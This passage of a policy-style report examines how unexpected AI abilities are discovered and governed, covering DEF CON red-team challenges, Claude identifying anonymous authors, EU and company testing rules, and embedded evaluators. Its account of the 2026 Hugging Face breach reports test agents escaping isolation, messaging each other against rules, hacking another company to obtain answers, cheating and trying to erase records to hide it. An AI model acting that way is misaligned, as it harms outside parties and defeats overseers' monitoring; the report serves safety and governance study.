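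OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the main findings of a later report on the event. The most successful approaches were hard to distinguish from ordinary prompting, so people could bring out false or biased answers by accident. Analysts who examined the conversations afterwards also noticed that models usually matched the hostility of a user's messages without making it worse, and sometimes calmed the conversation down. None of the 21 challenges tested for this, which suggests that the records of a narrow exercise can reveal behaviour outside its aims.

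However, the records did not identify which company's model had produced each answer, and some models had little safety training while others ran behind additional filters. The analysts could therefore say much less about what any particular system could do than about language models as a group.

The 2024 challenge came closer to looking for the unexpected. Shea-Blymyer (2024) explains in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* that participants had to find flaws missing from the model card, which describes what a model is meant to do and how well it does it. Like the bonus for confident errors, this rule rewarded people for contradicting what the developer believed. But an unexpected strength would have counted only if someone could present it as a flaw. In *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, welcomes the event's attention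 to process and rigour, and asks whether companies themselves do much beyond writing adversarial prompts.

Public events can reduce shared blind spots by bringing in different people. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the 2024 report on the DEF CON event, argues in ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* that they capture a wider range of perspectives than a typical professional team. But people at an American hacker conference still have a lot in common. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024) explains that Singapore's government helped organise its own challenge in November 2024 because existing red teaming was mostly Western-focused and could miss content that is harmful in other cultures. Such a challenge is the right remedy for the blind spot in the earlier calculation, although its participants were also looking for a known category of harm.

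### Recognising an author from a few paragraphs

People who explore models for their own reasons can follow up anything that looks odd. The journalist Kelsey Piper runs a set of private tests whenever a major company releases a model. In one, she pastes in part of an unpublished draft and asks who wrote it. Piper (2026) reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a draft about a television programme. Models from two other companies guessed other writers.

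She then tried writing that was further from her published work. Claude identified her from a school progress report, a film review and a college application essay that she had written 15 years earlier. It also recognised her fantasy fiction, but needed about 500 words to do so. To check whether Claude was identifying her from her account, she had a friend repeat the test on his own computer, and she also sent the text through Anthropic's interface for programmers. Both gave the same result.

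Claude could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their real names. In one case it instead named Piper and another member of the real author's online chat group. She suspects the model picks up stylistic habits that friends share. Its explanations of how it recognised her were often nonsense, so asking it would not have been a reliable way to learn about the ability.

Other people soon reported similar results. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), by his own description a very minor internet writer, found that the model reliably recognised him, even though it claimed to know nothing about him when he asked directly. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its journalist Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. This is weaker evidence than Piper's drafts, because the book could have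 been in the model's training data.

The checks were good for an informal discovery but well short of a controlled experiment. In a forum discussion of *Claude knows who you are*, a user said his model could identify him from his saved instructions alone, so those instructions could spoil a test. One of Piper's readers at first got the names of writers listed in his own settings, but consistently got Piper's name after deleting the list. Another reader suggested that Claude might have learned that Piper plays this guessing game, making her a likely answer. Other writers' tests count against this as a full explanation, but Claude did wrongly name Piper as the author of a friend's text. A proper test would measure how often Claude names her as the author of writing by people who resemble her.

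The task was also less new than the news coverage implied. The *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* (Gwern, 2023) lists work on models that infer who wrote a text or what the writer is like. It includes formal papers going back to 2023, but many entries are blog posts, forum comments and personal anecdotes. In March 2026, a month before Piper's discovery, *LLM-Assisted Deanonymization* (Schneier, 2026) quoted a study in which AI agents matched anonymous online accounts to real people with high precision among tens of thousands of candidates. Those agents combined clues about a person's life with web searches, while Piper told Claude not to search. Researchers had therefore already measured a closely related ability, and Piper added evidence that a short passage could be enough.

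The ability was harder to see in the next version of Claude, Opus 4.8. *Claude Doesn't Know Who You Are*, a follow-up post, reports that this model refused the task much more often and never recognised the post's author when it did guess. Another writer needed four rounds of persuasion to get the model to try, and his name was not among its first twenty guesses. But the same model had recognised him from 500 words of a different piece. He added that Claude models had been able to identify him since Opus 4.5, well before Piper's article.

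The newer model may have lost some of the skill, or Anthropic may have trained it to decline such requests, perhaps to protect people's privacy. The model may also still have the skill but guess poorly for some other reason. The forum's users could not tell from its answers which explanation was right. Someone who tested only Opus 4.8 might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't recognise authors.

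### Probing models before chat training

A commenter on the follow-up post suggested giving the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro a blog post followed by the words "Posted by" and seeing which name it supplied. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to behave as a chat assistant, so comparing its answers with the chat version's would help to show whether chat training had hidden the ability.

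Some forum writers argue that evaluators should explore base models much more broadly. Chat training discourages a model from inventing facts, and can do so partly by making it less likely to offer bold guesses, so a chat model may not name an author even when its best guess would be right. A base model continues the text, and the likely continuation of an essay may include its author's name. In one second-hand account, the base version of GPT-4 repeatedly identified the engineer Eric Drexler while he used it as a writing assistant. Slatton's suspicion that chat training had made GPT-4's chess ability harder to elicit fits this argument.

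A controlled test gives a precise answer to one question, while long, unstructured use produces many observations of uncertain value. Supporters of unstructured use compare it to Jane Goodall's years of watching chimpanzees in the wild. They expect it to be better at finding things nobody had thought to look for, and they accept that someone must then check the discoveries under controlled conditions.

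Critics can reply that recognising a writer is not very impressive or dangerous, and that evaluators have more urgent abilities to test, such as breaking into computer systems. Supporters answer that a minor ability can contribute to a serious one. A model that can infer who someone is might be better at winning that person's trust, and a test that looked only for familiar kinds of fraud could miss this. Supporters also want to forecast the abilities of later models, the most important of which may not resemble anything on today's lists.

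The case for some free exploration seems strong, because it takes few resources and evaluators know that chat training affects what models will do. But there is much less reason to treat the results as evidence of how many abilities are hidden. Explorers remember a model's correct guesses and may not count the rest. Base models also constantly produce plausible inventions, so an observer who expects hidden insight will find plenty to misread. A record of every attempt, including the failures, would make the anecdotes far more useful.

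### What people and automated explorers can each find

Piper knew the answer and nobody had published it, an advantage that a language model writing test questions would lack. Other users know where they took a photograph, what a private joke means or how their own experiment turned out. A large crowd therefore knows many answers that no benchmark contains. Automated Capability Discovery could propose testing whether a model recognises authors, but it would have no unpublished drafts with known authors to use.

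Anyone who wants to repeat the experiment needs new writing, because Piper printed several of her test passages in her article. Later models may learn them in training, and a model with web access could look them up.

People are therefore well placed to find untried abilities, especially ones connected with ordinary life or unusual hobbies. Automated explorers can propose more tasks for less money, but their proposals come from a few models with similar training. For under-elicited abilities, whether people or automated searches have the advantage depends on what is missing. People have discovered new ways of posing a problem, such as giving a model a chess game to continue. Once someone has named the target, an automated search can try far more variations than a person would. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes agents, built by the non-profit Transluce, that learn to write realistic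 prompts to bring out a specified rare behaviour. Such a search can raise *p*, while adding people mostly raises *N*.

Neither approach works well when success is hard to recognise. If one person in 100,000 knows enough to see that an answer is right, a random group the size of the 2023 DEF CON crowd would have only about a 2% chance of including such a person. Organisers could invite specialists instead, but they would first have to guess which field the unknown ability belongs to.

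Crowds can occasionally judge something that no member can judge well alone. If 1,001 people each have a 52% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. But if a misleading appearance lowers each person's chance to 48%, it will be right only about 10% of the time. The vote would look equally decisive in both cases, so nobody could tell them apart without another way to check the answer.

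This problem gets worse if a model surpasses its users. Many of them may see a correct answer that none can follow, and they will probably dismiss it as an error, especially since models make so many real ones. In that case, a larger crowd would see more of these answers without reporting more of them. An outcome test or a proof checker could still confirm such an answer, but only if someone kept it.

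## What developers and regulators do about abilities no test looked for

Developers organise their safety rules mainly around dangers already identified. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced AI models requires every developer to assess four. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists them as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the system, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets this code and a Californian law, covers the same four.

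Some measures can work without anyone naming the ability first. Developers can explore a model without a fixed list of abilities to test for, reassess it whenever it changes, release it gradually, monitor its use and report accidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which showed how well several of these measures worked.

### Open-ended testing in the EU

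The EU's AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which in practice means the most advanced models on the European market. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet these duties. Measure 3.2 of its safety and security chapter requires evaluations to include "open-ended testing of the model to improve the understanding of the systemic risk". Testers should look for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

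This duty applies only to risks the company has already identified. Testers have to look for unexpected cyberattack abilities, for example, but not for a new skill that fits none of the listed risks. The measure also doesn't specify how much open-ended testing is enough. A separate process can add risks to the company's list, using incidents, expert interviews and user reports, but it depends on someone having noticed the ability.

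METR (2025) published a framework, built around the Code, that includes open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours. An earlier version had a section on what to do with the findings. This step is easy to neglect, but a tester's odd observation changes nothing until someone turns it into a test or a safeguard.

The Code also gives regulators a small chance to notice what a company missed. The company must send the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If an odd behaviour occurs in 1% of an evaluation's examples, a random sample of five has about a 5% chance of including it. The AI Office can ask for more, and would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour.

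The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI developments and working out how these affected the Office's work. They recommended a dedicated unit for this.

Companies may follow the Code or find another way to comply with the Act. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). Meta must still obey the Act if it offers a model of this kind in Europe, but it has not promised to do this open-ended testing.

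### OpenAI's search for "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's 2023 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, set up a workstream to identify new categories of risk, or "unknown unknowns", as they emerged. Aleksander Madry, who led the company's preparedness work, promised in a statement to the US Senate that this process would run continuously. As part of it, OpenAI held a public contest for ideas about unusual but plausible dangers. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the ten best entries each won $25,000 in credits for using its models.

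The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, focuses on three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. The Decoder reports that a capability counts as relevant only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

These criteria stop the company from working on far-fetched dangers. They also exclude most of the abilities discussed in this report, at least at first, because nobody can measure an ability they don't recognise or judge the plausibility of a danger they haven't thought of. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* introduces research categories for less settled dangers, to help the company understand emerging capabilities. OpenAI can therefore study a danger on less evidence, but someone still has to propose the category.

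### Reassessing a model when it changes

Developers can also use general signs of change to decide when to test again. Companies that follow the Code run light, often automated evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, computing power used in training, the number of users or access to new tools. They must do a full risk assessment before release and repeat it if they have reason to think their original case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because of further training, new tools or a near miss. They must also update the report on their most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

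The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to reassess a model once its "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods, reached four times that of the last model it had fully assessed. The policy also required a reassessment after six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques.

Triggers like these are based on what causes new abilities, so nobody has to predict which ability will appear. But they determine only when to test, not what to test for, so a developer that runs the same tests on a stronger model will still miss any ability those tests don't cover.

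The Code also requires companies to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should allow for evaluations that didn't bring out a model's full ability and for improvements after testing. This helps if evaluators tested for an ability and scored it too low, but they have no score to add a margin to if they never tested for it.

### Staged release, monitoring and incident reports

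In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, then expands access as it learns how people use the model. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview. The Code lists staged access as an example of a safeguard but does not require it.

A simple calculation shows what staging can achieve. Suppose people use a harmful ability *r* times a day, the developer has a probability *q* of noticing each use, and it takes *D* days to stop the harm after first noticing it. The average number of harmful uses by then is

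1/*q* + *rD*

If there are 50 harmful uses a day, the developer notices one in ten, and it takes nine days to respond after noticing the first, an average of 460 harmful uses occur before the response is complete. If the developer had staged the release, starting with 2% of users, and they behaved like the rest, there would be one harmful use a day and an average of 19 in total. Nearly all the benefit comes from limiting harm during the nine-day response. An average of ten harmful uses would still occur by the time the developer noticed one, but over about ten days instead of a few hours.

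Monitoring can increase *q*. The Code's examples include collecting user feedback, watching public forums, paying people who report flaws, and analysing records of use in ways that protect privacy. Companies must also give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable released version, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safety restrictions. The less restricted version could reveal abilities that safety training has made harder to see. Companies can't normally delay publication of these evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

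If a model does contribute to serious harm, the Code sets deadlines for a first report to the AI Office.

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

These categories describe harms, so a company must report a harm even if it never imagined the ability that caused it. But the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the harm began. Companies don't have to send a separate incident report for each near miss, though a near miss can require them to reassess the model.

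*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed specialists and found that 70% to 91% of them, depending on the type of risk, agreed that sharing information about incidents, near misses and security threats would effectively reduce the danger. For outside audits before release, the range was 62% to 87%. These figures reflect what the specialists expected, not how well the measures have worked.

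### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI uses a test called ExploitGym to check whether models can find and exploit security flaws. In July 2026 it ran the test on several models, including an internal research model it did not intend to release. It ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products, to measure their full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately in isolated environments, but they reached the internet, exchanged messages and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

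The agents were looking for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating, but believed that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. The program did not check this, so the attack did not raise their scores, and a developer looking only at those scores would not have known about it.

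The breach followed two months of smaller incidents, which the company describes in that account and in a longer technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One agent left a note for others in shared software | |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet | An internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the shared software | A security alert led staff to the messages, but they advised that the test could continue |
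| 4–5 July | Heavy use by agents made the software fail | OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack |

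On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to cancel them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered that it was responsible for the attack when it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled the credentials.

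The alert that exposed the problem came 68 days after the first note, but people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. The senior staff handling the July failure did not know about the message board their colleagues had found in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to see warning signs and to act on them. The alerts came from ordinary security monitoring, which picked up unusual network activity, a software failure and odd account behaviour without anyone having to predict that agents would work together.

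Much of this was an unforeseen use of known abilities. ExploitGym measures skill at breaking into software, so OpenAI knew that its models had some of that skill, but it did not foresee that they would use it against real companies to get test answers. OpenAI also trains some agents to cooperate, and it believes the forbidden messages resulted from that training. Its 2025 research categories included long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards, so the company had named the general kind of danger in advance.

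The agents' combined ability is a better candidate for an ability no one had tested. ExploitGym scored each agent on its own task, but the agents shared discoveries and divided up work, which OpenAI says could take them well beyond what any of them could achieve alone. To measure how much working together added, evaluators would have to compare the same agents with and without a message board. Such tests are difficult to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results can vary for many more reasons when evaluators move from one model to many agents.

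Some of the general measures would not have helped much. Staged release has no effect on a model that never leaves the company, and the Code's full assessment is due before a model goes on the market. A trigger based only on scale would not have distinguished the research model from GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model of comparable scale that played a smaller part in the breach.

OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests, locked away the research model and paused some training. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning, or "chain of thought", during all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company also built a test to measure how readily models compromise the systems around them,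 a behaviour it had not foreseen. On this test, the instructions and software that come with its public products reduced the behaviour more than a hundredfold.

OpenAI had this kind of monitoring before the breach but did not use it on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved its monitors for the investigation using what it knew about the breach. If the current system includes those improvements, detecting this breach is easier than detecting the next unexpected behaviour will be.

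METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, independently analysed how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so their review left out the warning signs in May and June. Those signs are the most useful part for anyone trying to catch the next unfamiliar behaviour sooner.

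### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator usually gets a model shortly before release and tests it. An evaluator who works inside the company can also watch training, read incident records and ask staff what has surprised them. At OpenAI, an evaluator who spoke to the right team in late May could have heard about the agents' messages six weeks before the breach.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators this kind of access. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. That month both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI. NPR reports that the accord includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

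Anthropic has gone further towards keeping this promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that by 15 October six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems similar to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge, but it can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, needs the company's approval to publish.

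OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. They may publish what they learn from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently.

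These assignments also limit what evaluators are likely to find. Apollo will assess four claims about whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. That danger is important, but evaluators already know about it. METR's broader access at Anthropic gives it more room to pursue something nobody expected, though six people may not have enough time to do so.

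Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. Anthropic is paying Accenture, another of its evaluators, and the two already run a joint business group, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

Evaluators will hear less about unexplained behaviour if a developer's employees are afraid to mention it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

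### Is it enough to detect abilities by their effects?

A developer that relies on monitoring expects to notice an unknown ability by its effects before it does serious harm. This is reasonable if each model is only slightly more capable than the last. A new ability would probably appear first in a weak or unreliable form and cause minor incidents, which the developer could study before building anything stronger. Monitoring can also catch abilities that nobody has imagined, which tests for known dangers would miss.

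The Hugging Face breach partly supports this view. The agents started with a failed attempt to reach the internet and a note asking for a missing file, and took two months to break into another company. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's records, it found that cheating and forbidden communication had become more common during training. Better monitoring would probably have revealed the trend. The damage was also limited, and OpenAI calls the breach a "warning shot".

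But a small improvement in ability can cause a large increase in harm, since a slightly more accurate model may start to complete long plans it used to fail at. Connecting many agents can also add abilities without any change to the underlying model. The Hugging Face case shows that an organisation can see a series of mild warnings without understanding them.

Detecting an ability by its effects also requires at least one harmful use, so 1/*q* in the calculation above can't fall below 1, however good the monitoring is. A company can recover from one stolen password, but one use of an ability to design a dangerous virus could be catastrophic. If someone has stolen a model or its developer has published it for download, *D* may have no limit, because nobody can withdraw every copy.

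Some effects are also hard to see. If a diagnostic system used race to make worse decisions about some patients, each mistake might look like an ordinary error, so *q* would be close to zero. Systems may hide what they do, too. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes tried to erase or alter records to hide their cheating from the evaluator. The agents stated this intention plainly in their written reasoning, but monitoring would be much harder if later models concealed their reasoning or did not write it down.

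Developers have to rely more on other protections against harms like these. Security can limit what a system can reach, whatever its abilities. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls, so that an agent that gets past one still faces the others. But engineers still have to make assumptions about what an attacker could do. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment before the breach, and its agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about. Isolation also gives little protection against abilities such as persuasion, which works through the text a system is allowed to produce.

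Legal liability could give developers a reason to look for dangerous abilities that aren't on the official list. Under a negligence rule, a developer might avoid paying by arguing that nobody could have foreseen the ability. Strict liability would make it pay anyway. But victims are paid only after the harm, and a company can't fully compensate them for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth.

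Slowing development can help even when nobody knows which ability will come next. It gives evaluators more time to explore a model and allows monitoring to reveal problems before a stronger model exists. It also delays useful products and may let competitors move ahead, which makes it hard for one company to do alone. After the breach, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. The time needed depends partly on how quickly problems are discovered. If another problem took 68 days to discover, a company that started a new training run every month would have started two more by then.
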